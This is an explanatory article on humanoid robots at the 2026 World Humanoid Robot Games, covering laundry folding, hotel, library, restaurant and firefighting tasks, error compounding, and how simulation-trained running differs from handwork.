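Even gripping a T-shirt takes precision, because the fabric is around half a millimetre thick and fingers that reach half a millimetre too deep can pick up the back panel along with the front. On a hard table, a robot can find the exact height of the fabric by lowering its fingers until the table stops them, but a mattress gives way. Galbot's founder, Wang He, said that this makes folding on a bed far harder than folding on a table, as do the sheet's wrinkles, the varying friction and the risk of catching the sheet along with the shirt. TMTPost quotes him as a reason to admire G1, but his explanation is physically sound.

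### Folding one T-shirt

When a robot takes a crumpled T-shirt out of a laundry basket, the rim blocks part of the view from its head, and its hand blocks most of the rest once it reaches in. G1 solved this in the washing task with a wrist camera that went into the basket with the gripper. Almost any grip will do at this stage, as long as only one garment comes out, but if the shirt is wrapped around a towel, the robot will pull out both.

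The shirt now hangs from one hand like a long rag. The robot needs to find the collar and shoulders, because all the later folds depend on them. A T-shirt's four openings look much alike when it is crumpled, and a robot that mistakes a sleeve for the collar will fold the shirt sideways. The robot can narrow down the possibilities by gripping the lowest point with its other hand, since that is usually a corner of the hem or the end of a sleeve. After one or two such changes of grip, the shirt hangs in a shape the robot can recognise.

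Next the robot must tell the inside of the shirt from the outside. Raised seams, a label or the faint back of a print mark the inside. A robot that misses these signs could still fold an inside-out shirt neatly. Turning the shirt right side out is much harder than detecting the problem, because the robot must reach in through the hem, grip a shoulder it can't see and pull the whole shirt through itself. The reports on the household event don't mention any inside-out garments.

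The robot flattens the shirt by laying it down and pulling the wrinkles out from opposite sides. If the outline then shows only one sleeve, the other is probably trapped underneath, and the robot should free it before the first fold.

The folds are fairly simple by comparison, though they look like the main task. The robot brings both sides to the middle and then the hem up to the collar. Small errors grow along the way. If the first fold is three degrees off, the far end of a 70-centimetre shirt will be 3.7 centimetres out of place. The shirt's body also gets thicker, going from two layers of fabric to four once the sides meet in the middle and eight after the next fold. The gripper must hold all the layers without letting the inner ones slide.

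Then the robot has to check its work for the kinds of faults that lose points in the LeHome Challenge (2025), a garment-folding contest. A perfect step there earns 5 points, one that leaves creases or a misaligned edge earns 2.5, and an incomplete one earns nothing.

If a sleeve slips from the gripper halfway through a fold, the robot will have trouble feeling it, because a sleeve weighs perhaps 15 grams and the load on the arm falls by only 0.15 newtons. A better clue is that the fingers close completely instead of stopping at the thickness of the fabric. The robot must then look at the shirt again and return to whichever step suits the shirt's new shape, which may be the step it was on or one much earlier.

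Teaching a robot to retry failed grips can help more than making each grip more reliable. As a hypothetical example, suppose that folding a shirt takes eight grips and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. A robot that never notices a failure will finish 43 percent of its shirts. Halving the failure rate of each grip would raise that to 66 percent. If the robot instead kept the same grip but noticed every miss and tried once more, it would finish 92 percent.

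A robot needs suitable training data to learn to recover from mistakes. Before the event, 央视新闻's *叠衣服做家务 人形机器人开启赛前冲刺训练* (2026) visited teams practising in a mock-up of the contest inside the National Speed Skating Oval. One team had fitted cameras to its robot's head and hands and was repeatedly recording folding sessions to train its model. Zhang Zhizheng, co-founder of a robot company, said his team combined five kinds of data: material from the internet, recordings of people, simulations, teleoperated runs and the robot's own trials. The last kind matters most for recovery because it includes the robot's own mistakes, such as dropping a sleeve, which are missing from examples of clean folds.

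### On a table or in the air, with one arm or two

Flattening the shirt first lets the robot see the shirt's shape. The robot can also stop and correct itself, because the table holds each finished fold while the hands move elsewhere. However, this method takes extra time and needs a clear surface larger than the shirt.

Gravity helps straighten a garment that a robot holds in the air. When a robot holds a 150-gram T-shirt up by the shoulders, the shirt's full weight, about 1.5 newtons, pulls on the fabric just below the hands. If the robot instead drags the shirt across a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4, friction pulls back with only 0.6 newtons, so hanging pulls the fabric 2.5 times as hard. In both cases the pull falls to zero at the free end, so the hem is the last part to lose its wrinkles.

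Folding a shirt in the air is difficult because the shirt swings and the robot has to hold each finished fold in place, which soon leaves it without a free hand. It seems sensible to shake the shirt out in the air and then fold it on a surface, as many people do.

A single arm is cheaper than two and has no second arm to collide with. It can fold a shirt that already lies flat by carrying one edge over at a time, but it holds a long edge at only one point, so the rest sags and trails behind. The case for two arms is strong when the shirt is crumpled, because they can hold both ends of an edge to keep it straight and can pull the fabric in opposite directions. A single arm can pull only against the weak friction of the table.

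The organisers of the LeHome Challenge provided two arms fixed at a white table and let teams choose their method. The clothes were children's sizes because the arms had a short reach. In the simulated round, each team's model had to fold 20 garments, five of them new to it, from three starting states each, for a total of 60 trials. In the real round, folding a style the model hadn't seen before earned one and a half times the points. The challenge tested folding more thoroughly than the household event, in which a robot folded two garments per run, but the household event tested whether a robot could still fold after tidying a living room and opening a door.

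### Hanging clothes went wrong most often

According to TMTPost, no task in the household event had a higher failure rate than hanging up the washing. The referees said that after a day and a half of competition, only one team had managed it smoothly by alternating hands.

The shirt lay flat, and the robot had to find the collar. One hand lifted the collar open while the other picked up a thin hanger the same colour as the shirt and slid one end inside. The robot then had to pull the other side of the collar over the hanger's other end, lift the shirt and hook the hanger over the rail.

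Part of the difficulty in hanging a T-shirt is geometric. An ordinary hanger is about 40 centimetres wide and the collar is less than half that, so the hanger has to enter at an angle, slide towards one sleeve and come back under the other shoulder. Meanwhile, the robot must hold the collar open, guide the hanger and stop the shirt from sliding away. With only two hands for these three jobs, it has to switch between them, and the collar can fall shut at every switch. If the hanger is the same colour as the shirt, the cameras also have little contrast to distinguish them. If the hanger's tip goes under the shirt instead of into it, the robot may not notice until it lifts the hanger and leaves the shirt behind.

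The referees' remark is the most specific evidence of failure from the apartment, and it fits the organisers' decision to give the laundry room the most points. But it doesn't mean that 37 of 38 teams failed. The event lasted three days, so perhaps half the teams had competed by the time of the remark, and some may have hung up their clothes by another method. Hanging also came last, after many chances to lose time or get stuck. None of the reports describes how the other attempts went wrong.

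### Can robots do the laundry?

Wai-keung Fung, a senior lecturer in robotics at Cardiff Metropolitan University, writes in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that no robot system can yet reliably handle the whole laundry process. He includes carrying the basket to the machine, sorting clothes for different programmes, and taking them out, hanging, folding and ironing them.

He argues that laundry is hard for robots because it varies so much. A shirt may be inside out, a sleeve may be hidden under another garment, and trousers may be twisted round a towel. People shake the shirt, feel the fabric slip and adjust their grip almost without thinking, but engineers have to work out separately how a robot can do each of these things. A factory can arrange for parts to arrive in predictable positions, but a family with children and pets can't keep a home that predictable, so a robot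 that replays the same movements will eventually fail there.

Fung adds that one robot's skill doesn't transfer directly to another. A specialist laundry machine might have rigid arms, overhead cameras and grippers designed for fabric. A humanoid has cameras in its head and different hands, and one with legs may have to shift its hips and feet to keep its balance as it reaches across a table. It could still learn from the machine what a good fold looks like or how to recognise a trapped sleeve. Open X-Embodiment, a research project that has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot, is trying to make it possible for robots to learn from other types in this way.

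G1's win does not refute Fung, mainly because his claim is about reliability, and a robot can succeed once and still fail often. The event also left out ironing, and none of the reports mentions sorting clothes by wash programme. The win does rule out a stronger claim that readers might take from his article, that robots can't yet get through a long series of laundry tasks at all. His case would be more convincing with failure rates, which he doesn't give. The apartment at least provided a fair setting. 虎嗅网's *机器人运动会的奖牌，到底说明什么？* (2026) points out that companies' own videos are hard to compare because they differ in difficulty and editing.

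The Italian magazine Internazionale made the stronger claim in the headline of its translation of Glickman's report, "Robots break records but don't fold laundry". The report appeared in *Nature* on 27 August, a week after the household event ended, but its text contains no result from that event. It mentions folding laundry twice. Karen Liu of Stanford says that most people would expect a backflip to be harder than folding laundry, but that folding is much harder for a humanoid. Aya Durbin, who leads the design of the humanoid Atlas at Boston Dynamics, names folding as one of the jobs people would like to hand over.

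Liu's expert judgement that the task is difficult is well founded, given how cloth behaves, but Liu did not say that robots can't fold. The failure that Glickman documents involved nails and a cork board, not laundry. By the time the headline appeared on 3 September, G1 had folded a T-shirt and a pair of jeans on a soft bed and put them away in a wardrobe. A headline about hanging up the washing would have been more accurate.

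## Hotel, library, restaurant and firefighting jobs

In several other practical events, as in the household one, a robot had to finish a series of different tasks within a time limit. Robots worked in hotel rooms, among library shelves, behind a restaurant counter and at a fire brigade. Reports name most of the winners, but they give the number of robots that finished only for the firefighting event, and only for the first of two days.

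| Event | Setting | Time limit | Gold medal | Other known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Rooms and corridors of a Beijing hotel | 30 min | | |
| Library | School library | 30 min | AgiBot, probably autonomous | |
| Restaurant | Replica of a fast-food counter | 20 min | Galbot, autonomous | Few of 30-odd robots finished in the opening round |
| Supermarket | Replica of a shop | | Galbot, autonomous | |
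| Firefighting | Outdoor course at a fire brigade | 30 min | AgiBot, probably teleoperated | 3 of 12 teams finished on the first day |
| Park | Paths and lawns beside the main venue | 30 min | | |

According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, the company AgiBot won six of the 12 job events outside the hand contests. Another company, Galbot, won three, including the household event. That apparently left three for everyone else, so the average robot was probably much worse than the winners. Published accounts mostly describe the winners' runs.

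### Half an hour in a hotel

More than ten teams competed at the Beijing Continental Grand Hotel on 16 and 17 August. According to the Beijing News, a robot had to load two suitcases and two bags onto a luggage trolley, push it to a given room, unload everything and take the trolley back. It then had to fetch a towel, two pairs of slippers and two bottles of water from a cleaning trolley, hang the towel flat on its rack, and put the bottles on a corner cabinet and the slippers under the bedside table. Lastly, it had to smooth the bedding and put two dirty towels and a piece of rubbish into the correct bins.

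Li Ziye, who ran the event, named four difficulties. A working hotel is less orderly than a laboratory, so robots have more trouble navigating and avoiding obstacles. Towels and bedding change shape. A robot pushing a loaded trolley has trouble keeping its balance. The task also has many steps, so the robot must keep running reliably and tolerate faults until the end.

Handling a trolley is difficult, especially for a robot on legs. If a robot takes one second to stop a loaded 60-kilogram trolley moving at a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second, the trolley pulls on its hands with a force of 72 newtons. With the hands a metre above the floor, the tipping torque is 72 newton-metres. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of gravity is 12 centimetres behind its toes can resist about 71 newton-metres, so it would start to topple unless it leaned back or took a step. A robot of the same weight on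 a wheeled base that reaches 30 centimetres in front of its centre of gravity can resist two and a half times as much.

Zhang Yizhuo, a contestant from a joint team of Renmin University and X-Humanoid, thought the building was the biggest obstacle. The narrow corridors made it hard to manoeuvre with the luggage.

Judges counted completed tasks and collisions and considered how smoothly a robot worked, an organiser said in *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test*. Li's list is an expert's view of what makes the job hard. The accounts of the event don't include scores or the number of robots that finished, so it is unclear how often each difficulty stopped a robot.

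### Picking up a book that lies flat

The library event took place at a Beijing secondary school. Robots had to collect returned books, shelve books and look for errors on the shelves, in that order, according to Ecns.cn's *Robots compete at library-themed event in Beijing* (2026). According to 北京日报, a robot moved five books from a table to a trolley and parked the trolley, put two of the books on the right shelves, and then found and returned one misplaced book. Judges deducted points if a book fell, if its label didn't face upwards on the trolley or if it stuck out from the shelf.

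The five books lay flat on the table, so a hand couldn't get its fingers underneath. 北京日报 watched three robots deal with this:

- A teleoperated robot on two legs tried to pick the books up with its dexterous hands. One slipped and fell to the floor. The robot moved on to the next book and managed to hold it by gripping with one hand and steadying with the other.
- A robot with two-jaw grippers pushed the books towards the edge of the table until part of each one stuck out, and then gripped that part from above and below.
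- TianYi, X-Humanoid's wheeled robot, lifted the books from above with a suction cup. It placed all five on the trolley with the labels up, and none fell over.

The two simpler tools did better than the human-like hand. A suction cup 4 centimetres across with a pressure difference of 20 kilopascals can lift about 2.5 kilograms, more than enough for a school book. But it works only on a smooth, fairly flat surface, and a book on a full shelf exposes only its narrow spine. TianYi's team had also added a tool for clamping books, presumably for the shelves.

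Qi Zhangfei, the chief referee, said that the tasks got harder as the job went on. Searching for one misplaced book is a harder test of vision than shelving two. If the four shelves held 200 books and the robot misread one label in 100, it would find about two books that seemed misplaced but weren't, besides the one that was. A robot that acted on its first reading would probably move a correctly shelved book. It would need to recheck the label of every book that seemed misplaced before touching it.

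AgiBot's wheeled robot G2 won. Its engineers told 紫牛新闻 that they had mapped the library and marked the important positions beforehand, and that an openly available vision model read the labels. They described the software as an autonomous decision-making system, so the run was probably autonomous. The map made the job easier, although a robot working in a library would also have one.

### The tongs that stopped many robots

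In the restaurant event, a judge ordered two items, such as a steamed bun and a dumpling. The robot had to pick them up with tongs, heat food in a microwave, pour a drink of at least 200 millilitres, and carry the food and drink to a handover area. It could lose points for spilling too much. The food was fake, so a robot couldn't tear a bun by squeezing it too hard.

More than 30 robots took part over two days from 19 August. A referee told 北京日报 that many teams got no further than the first task because their robots had trouble recognising and picking up the tongs. This was particularly hard for autonomous robots, the referee said. The drinks machine was also difficult because its button was tiny. Few teams completed the whole order.

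Sixteen teams competed in a later round, presumably after qualifying. 北京日报 reports that Galbot's team won by completing all three tasks in the fastest autonomous time. This wording suggests that at least one other autonomous robot finished, though the newspaper doesn't mention one.

The entrants ranged from home-made machines to the products of well-funded companies. One contestant, Yang Bingchuan, had built a robot with a partly 3D-printed shell for less than 80,000 yuan, or about $12,000. Yang steered it remotely and didn't finish. A failure rate for the whole event would therefore be a poor guide to what the best humanoids can do.

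The Beijing News reports that robots attempted the supermarket event for the first time on 25 August. Gong Xiao of the organising committee told 中国之声 that in the factory assembly event, carrying boxes tests strength, sorting loose parts tests recognition, and inserting engine valves tests precise positioning and force control.

The factory packing event provides rare evidence about a robot that isn't built mainly for handwork. PNDbotics entered its full-size humanoid Adam in packing as well as the obstacle race and the high jump. Adam came fifth in the packing qualifiers and reached the final, according to China Daily's *Ningbo humanoid robots shine at world robot games* (2026). One model can therefore compete in both manual and athletic events, but Adam's rank doesn't show how many items it packed.

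### How many robots put out the fire?

The most widely quoted failure rate comes from the firefighting event. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) opens by reporting that nine of 12 teams failed. It then mentions that 23 teams entered and only three robots finished, so readers could easily conclude that 20 of 23 failed.

Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, reported from the event on Sunday 16 August, when 12 teams ran and three finished. The event continued on Monday, presumably with the other 11 teams. 北京日报 covered both days and reports that more than 20 teams took part. It says not many got as far as putting out the fire, but doesn't say how many did.

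The documented failure rate is 75 percent, but it covers only Sunday. Over both days, between three and 14 of the 23 teams could have finished, and 北京日报 suggests the number was near the lower end. The figure "three of 23" would be correct only if every robot failed on Monday.

### Boxes, valves and an extinguisher

The course was a maze of white boards about half a person's height, with a pile of bricks and wooden strips in the middle. A robot first had to find two hazardous substances, represented by labelled cardboard boxes, and send pictures of them to the judges. It then had to find and close three open valves of different types. After that, firefighters lit a fire in a barrel, and the robot had to find an extinguisher and put the fire out. The judges had to approve each task before the robot could start the next.

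Most robots had little trouble with the boxes. The valves were much harder because a robot had to use force as well as its cameras, and its hand had to follow the valve's fixed path. Suppose a robot misjudges the centre of a handwheel by one centimetre. After a sixth of a turn, it will be steering its hand towards a point one centimetre away from the part of the rim it is holding. A stiff arm that resists with 5 newtons per millimetre would push against the wheel with 50 newtons. An arm ten times softer would push with only 5, and the wheel would guide the hand back onto its path.

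A second emergency event required robots to clear a passage, open a window for ventilation and set up a cordon. Zhou Baizhen, who competed in it, similarly told Xinhua that the arm has to yield to the window and adjust its posture as the window slides, not just pull hard.

AgiBot said the extinguisher was the hardest part. It weighed 4.5 to 5 kilograms, which AgiBot's engineers said was far more than most humanoids' grippers could carry. The robot had to hold it with one hand and operate it with the other. A Beijing Daily reporter saw a robot crouch beside the extinguisher and try several times to grasp the handle. The robot then knocked the extinguisher over, which ended its run.

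AgiBot's team avoided the problem by fitting G2's wrist with a metal part that hooked under the extinguisher's handle, so the wrist held the weight instead of the gripper. The robot then put the extinguisher into a tilted holder on its wheeled base, which carried the weight from then on.

Human-like hands can lift some heavy objects, however. At the same Games, a robot won the heavyweight weightlifting event by raising a 16-kilogram barbell with two dexterous hands. But its engineers had specially trained it to keep harmful forces away from the hands, whose structure one engineer called the weakest link.

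Outdoor conditions made the tasks harder. It rained on the Sunday, and the light kept changing. Yang Liqi of UniX AI, a robot company whose machine was among the three finishers, thought this was one reason several teams failed that morning. Teleoperated robots had vision problems too, because their operators relied on the same cameras, and sunlight and flames interfered with what they saw in their virtual reality headsets.

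Probably no robot put out the fire entirely on its own. AgiBot's engineers told 紫牛新闻 that G2, which won the event, used a teleoperation system in it. If G2 used the system in its winning run, the halving rule limited it to 150 of the 300 points. An autonomous robot that completed all three tasks would have beaten it unless that robot lost at least half its points to penalties. UniX AI had programmed its robot to retry part of the extinguisher task, so some of its run may have been autonomous, but a person probably helped at some point.

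Zhao Weidong, deputy director of the organising committee's office, told Sun that many simulations of real work may still be at an early stage. He called them a starting point and a source of data. Some of his colleagues were less cautious about the Games as a whole.

### Why long jobs fail when most steps work

As the shirt-folding example showed, small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all of them succeed is

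*P* = *p*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time finishes a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99 percent more than doubles the completion rate, to 82 percent.

If the robot notices every failure and retries the step once, a step fails only if both attempts do, which gives

*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)²)ⁿ

| Success rate of each attempt | 20 steps without retries | 20 steps with one retry per step |
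|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

A robot that gets each step right 90 percent of the time and can retry a failed step once is as dependable as one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time but never detects its mistakes. Retries also take little time. At 95 percent per step, a robot makes one mistake on average in a 20-step job, so it repeats about one step.

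Both formulas assume that steps are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in another. Real failures often share a cause. Suppose each step succeeds 99 percent of the time in good light and 91 percent in bad light, and that half the runs take place in each. The average is still 95 percent, but the robot finishes 48 percent of its jobs instead of 36, because more of the failures fall in the runs with bad light. A contest held in the rain can therefore make a robot look much worse than it usually is.

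The calculation for retries also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is often unrealistic. A gripper too weak to lift an extinguisher will fail again, and a robot that has misread a label may misread it again from the same angle. If the second attempt works only half the time, a robot with a 95 percent success rate on the first attempt at each step finishes 60 percent of its 20-step jobs instead of 95 percent. A robot can improve its odds by changing something between attempts, such as its viewpoint or its grip.

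Some mistakes also leave the robot with a different and harder task. A dropped book is on the floor, and the handle of a fallen extinguisher is no longer at the expected height. The robot needs a separate skill for each situation, and its engineers may not have thought of them all.

The firefighting job shows how to use this arithmetic and where it stops being informative. The job has very roughly 25 steps:

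- six to find, recognise and photograph the two hazards
- twelve to find, reach, grip and turn the three valves
- seven to locate the fire and the extinguisher, then grip, lift, carry, aim and spray

If each of the 25 steps worked 95 percent of the time, 28 percent of robots would finish, close to the three out of 12 that finished on Sunday. But if 24 steps worked 99 percent of the time and lifting the extinguisher worked only 30 percent of the time, 24 percent would finish, so the number of finishers can't show which explanation is right. Eyewitnesses described easy boxes, harder valves and an extinguisher that most grippers couldn't carry, which suggests that a few very hard steps caused most of the failures.

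Engineers should deal with small, scattered errors by having the robot check its work and try again, but a step that nearly always fails needs a different tool or method, such as AgiBot's hook.

### How one robot knew when to stop trying

UniX AI's robot provided the best documented example of recovery at the Games. Its engineers allowed it up to three attempts to operate the extinguisher. After each one, the robot looked for white smoke, the sign that the extinguisher had discharged, and tried again only if it saw none. According to Sun, the robot's hand needed two attempts to line up with its target.

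If each attempt had a 60 percent chance of working, the robot would have had a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Checking for smoke was a good choice because it tests whether the extinguisher has worked, not just whether the robot has moved its hand to the right position. The check isn't foolproof, because a fire also produces smoke.

The robot was slower than a human firefighter. eWeek argues that this may not matter much if a robot finishes consistently and keeps people out of danger, and that recognising a failed action may be as important as getting it right the first time. The arithmetic supports the point about recognising failures, but whether slowness matters depends on the emergency, because a fire grows while the robot tries again.

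### The failures engineers named

Gao Naixiang, a software engineer at AgiBot, said the typical problems in the practical events were interrupted movements, misrecognised targets, and failed attempts to grasp or handle an object. AgiBot's robots won half of the job events, so Gao works for the most successful company in them. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) mistakenly calls him a Unitree engineer, but Yicai's Chinese report gives his employer as AgiBot.

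Gao doesn't say how common each problem was. In the runs that reporters described, failed grasps of the tongs, the fallen book and the extinguisher stand out. Recognition seems to have caused less trouble in the firefighting event, where most robots found the boxes. But this evidence is skewed towards failed grasps, because spectators can see a robot drop something but usually can't see why another is standing still. Jin Chenran, whose Tiangong team completed only one of the three firefighting tasks, described two problems that would be harder to see, a robot failing to recognise an object and its planning software choosing the wrong path.

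Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, gave the whole industry 60 marks out of 100. Zhao told Yicai that the industry lost the other 40 marks on stable fine handling over long periods.

### A different hand for every job

Many teams changed their robots' hands to suit the event. Beijing Daily reported that quite a few robots in the firefighting event had strong clamps instead of fingers, for turning valves and holding the extinguisher. In the park event, a team from the Harbin Institute of Technology found during practice that its gripper was the wrong shape and size. The team bought a clothes hanger and made it into a new gripper, which worked in the first task.

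Zhang Tan, a member of that team, concluded that no single type of gripper could meet all the demands of the event. But UniX AI used the same hardware in the restaurant and an emergency event and adapted only the software, which the company's Hu Rongqing took as a sign that the product is versatile.

Changing tools between jobs is sensible, but people can do it themselves, while these robots needed engineers to refit them between events. The usual argument for a humanoid is that one machine can do many jobs in places designed for people. A medal won with a special clamp is weak evidence for that argument, though it is good evidence that the robot can do that particular job.

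### Did robots improve on 2025?

Robots seem to have been slow at practical tasks at the first Games, a year earlier. One reportedly took more than 17 minutes to throw away nine pieces of rubbish, or almost two minutes per piece, and another took nearly five minutes to fetch three boxes of medicine, or about 100 seconds per box.

The 2026 organisers clearly expected robots to work faster than in 2025. Counting each pair of slippers as one object, a robot in the hotel event had to pick up and put down something 16 times: eight times with luggage, five with supplies and three with towels and rubbish. At the pace of the 2025 rubbish collector, this alone would have taken just over 30 minutes, leaving no time to make the bed or push the trolley. Without finishing times from the hotel event, it is impossible to tell whether robots met this expectation.

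The park event's litter task was the closest match to the 2025 rubbish task. After searching camping carts for banned items and reminding people not to walk on the grass, a robot had to pick up three pieces of litter, such as bottles, plastic bags and food boxes, and put each in the correct bin. 北京日报 calls this the hardest of the three tasks but doesn't report how long any robot took. A time would be hard to compare with the 2025 task because the robots worked outdoors in changing light.

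The household event offers better evidence of progress. Galbot's G1 finished all its chores in just over 26 minutes, only about 50% longer than the 2025 robot spent on nine pieces of rubbish. The best robots have very probably improved a great deal, but the size of the improvement is unknown because G1 won its event, while the two robots from 2025 may not have been the best in theirs. The tasks also differed, and Yicai reports that they were far more complex in 2026.

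The organisers could easily arrange a fair comparison by repeating the 2025 rubbish task with the same objects and the current robots, then publishing every team's time and control mode.

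## Why running records fell while handwork stayed hard

Progress in running is easier to measure than progress in housework. The winning 100-metre time fell by 60 percent in a year. The fastest robots probably learned to run through reinforcement learning in simulation, where a program tries out movements on a computer model of the robot and rewards the ones that work. This method works unusually well for running but much less well for most handwork.

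### How a robot learns to run

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Push the Limit* how they trained a 1.8-metre humanoid from Noetix Robotics. The robot ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, much slower than the record holder, but its training is a good example of the method.

The controller is a fairly small neural network. Fifty times a second, it takes in the desired speed and the last fifth of a second of readings from the robot's joints and balance sensor, and outputs a target angle for each of 17 joints. A simpler program turns these targets into motor forces. The controller receives no camera images.

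An untrained network produces useless movements, and the simulated robot soon falls. The training program scores every moment of every attempt and adjusts the network to make the better movements more likely. Huang and colleagues repeated this adjustment 10,000 times with 32,768 simulated robots training at once, which took eight graphics cards about 15 hours. If each robot took 24 control steps between adjustments, a common setting, the robots practised for a combined five years, equivalent to nearly eight million 20-second runs.

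The largest reward was for matching the desired speed. Robots also earned points for running in the right direction and keeping the torso upright, and lost points for sliding their feet, overstraining a joint or touching the ground with anything except a foot. Additional networks rewarded movements that resembled recordings of people.

The reward for direction shows how easily a computer can judge a runner. If θ is the angle between the robot's actual and intended directions, the error is *e* = 1 − cos θ and the reward at speeds above 2 metres per second is

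*r* = exp(−*e* / 0.49) − 0.1*e*

A robot running 10 degrees off course earns a reward of 0.97, and one running sideways earns 0.03. The simulation always has the exact value of θ, so the program can calculate the reward at every step without a human judge.

Engineers still have to choose the right thing to measure. The usual reward for steering depends on how fast the torso is turning, but a sprinter's torso swings with every stride. When Huang and colleagues used that reward, a simulated robot meant to run in a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres ran in one with a radius of 146.7 metres. With a reward based on direction instead, the radius was 24.2 metres.

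### From the simulation to the track

A computer model never matches a real robot exactly. The battery may be heavier than specified, the track more slippery, or the motors slower to respond. A controller trained on a single model can come to depend on that model's errors and then make the real robot fall.

Engineers therefore vary the model during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Huang and colleagues varied the friction, added or removed up to 5 kilograms of the robot's mass and delayed the motors by up to 20 milliseconds. A robot running at 7 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in that time. Every five to ten seconds, a simulated push changed the robot's speed by up to 1 metre per second. A controller that copes with these variations will probably cope with the real robot too, as long as the real values lie within the ranges used in training.

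Running skills learned in simulation can transfer almost perfectly to a real robot. *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained for Unitree's G1, a legged robot unrelated to Galbot's wheeled G1. At a target speed of 6 metres per second, the simulated robot averaged 5.96 and the real one 5.91. Training took six and a half hours on one graphics card. Walking takes even less time to learn, as *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports.

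The basic method is several years old. Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, used it to run five kilometres outdoors in 2021. Alan Fern, who helped build Cassie, saw no scientific advance in how the robots ran at a half marathon in Beijing in April 2026. He credited the improvement over the previous year to engineering and investment (Scientific American, *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human*, 2026).

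### Stronger motors and lighter legs

Much of that engineering went into the body. Compact, powerful motors can now move a leg quickly enough to keep a robot from falling when it runs at high speed. The motors also limited the speed of the Noetix robot, whose hip and knee joints used about 99 percent of their maximum torque at top speed. When Huang and colleagues relaxed the torque limits in simulation, the robot ran faster. A smaller robot with weaker motors took 22 seconds to run the 100 metres after the same kind of training.

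Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that the fastest robots have huge hip and knee motors, small arms, and light shins and feet. Light feet lose less energy when they hit the ground and are easier to swing. The torque needed to swing a weight rises with the square of its distance from the joint, so a kilogram at the ankle, 90 centimetres from the hip, needs nine times as much torque as one 30 centimetres away. Ding said cooling the motors was the bottleneck over long distances. The phone maker Honor solved this with liquid cooling in its robot Lightning, which won the half marathon.

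A stronger motor helps a sprinter with every stride, but it does little for a hand that closes its tweezers a millimetre off centre.

### What changes when a robot uses its hands

A running robot touches only the ground, usually with one foot at a time and always with the same soles. Engineers can vary the friction in training so that the controller learns a stride that works across the range. For handwork, there may be no single grip that works for every object. Suppose a thin paper cup slips if each finger presses with less than 1.25 newtons and buckles above 3, while a stiff waxed cup slips below 5 newtons and breaks above 8. No single force would hold both, so the robot has to find out which cup it is holding, by looking or by feeling it start to slip.

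Contact is also harder to simulate. A simulation advances in small time steps, and Huang and colleagues used 200 per second for running. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 per second for tennis, because a ball touches the racket for only a few milliseconds. At 200 steps per second, a ball travelling at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres between steps, more than its own diameter, and could pass straight through the racket. Smaller steps prevent this but take more computing time. In handwork, several fingers, a tool and an object may be touching at once, and small errors in the simulated friction can decide whether something sticks or slides. Cloth is harder still to simulate because its shape changes.

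Household objects also vary far more than running tracks. A controller trained on one bottle may fail on another with a different cap, and a real kitchen contains hundreds of objects that nobody has modelled.

Scoring is another obstacle. A simulated robot that stumbles one step forward immediately scores higher than one that stands still, so it can improve gradually from a very poor start. Folding a shirt requires many correct movements before there is a success to reward. If folding takes eight grips and an untrained robot gets each one right by luck 10 percent of the time, it will fold one shirt in 100 million attempts on average. Eight million attempts would probably produce no successes. Engineers can give points for partial progress, but then they need a program that can judge how close a crumpled shirt is to being folded.

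Weak rewards can keep a robot from learning even leg movements. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, turning on the spot earned only about 0.03 more per step than standing still. The robot learned to stand almost still, with both feet on the ground 97 percent of the time. A different scoring method raised the difference to at least 0.10, and the robot learned to turn. For handwork, many teams instead train robots on recordings of people doing the task, partly because good rewards are so hard to write.

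A running robot's mistakes are easy to detect. If it stumbles, its balance sensor registers the tilt within a fraction of a second, and the robot can try to correct it on the next step. A robot carrying empty tweezers may have no signal that anything is wrong. Roberts cites an object slightly out of reach and a package that shifts unexpectedly, neither of which a sprinter encounters on a flat track.

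### Does a backflip follow a set path?

Karen Liu of Stanford explained the contrast to Glickman. Running and backflips follow a precise path, she said, so the robot has the right movement and force available at every millisecond and doesn't need to "think". Folding has no such path, because the right movement depends on where the cloth has ended up.

Wei and colleagues' controller is almost a literal version of this idea. It calculates the target angle of each joint as

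*q*(target) = *q*(reference) + α*a*

where *q*(reference) comes from a pre-learned running cycle, *a* is a correction and α sets the size of the correction. Because running repeats itself, five short recordings of human movement, 14 seconds in all, were enough to produce the cycle. The fastest recording was at 3.4 metres per second, and the robot reached almost 6.

The correction term shows where Liu's description is too simple. A running robot constantly reacts to small disturbances and would soon fall if it only replayed its recording. But its corrections always return it to the same cycle. Handling a shirt has no such cycle, because a slipped sleeve may require a movement that wasn't in the original plan.

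### Does Moravec's paradox explain the gap?

Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, called the contrast at the Games an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. She said a backflip looks more impressive than plugging in a cable but is easier for a robot. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and mobility.

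Moravec counted mobility among the hard skills, so the running records are a partial exception to his paradox as he first stated it. They also fit his explanation badly. He argued that skills such as seeing and moving seem easy to people because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, and that they are hard to reproduce for the same reason. Animals were running long before anyone used a tool, so by that reasoning engineers should have found sprinting harder than plugging in a cable.

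The paradox is still a useful warning against judging a robot by how hard its task would be for a person, but it doesn't explain why robots learned some skills that people find effortless before others. The differences in simulation, scoring and variety explain that better. They also help explain why autonomous robots did well at weighing powder, where a scale measured the result of every spoonful.

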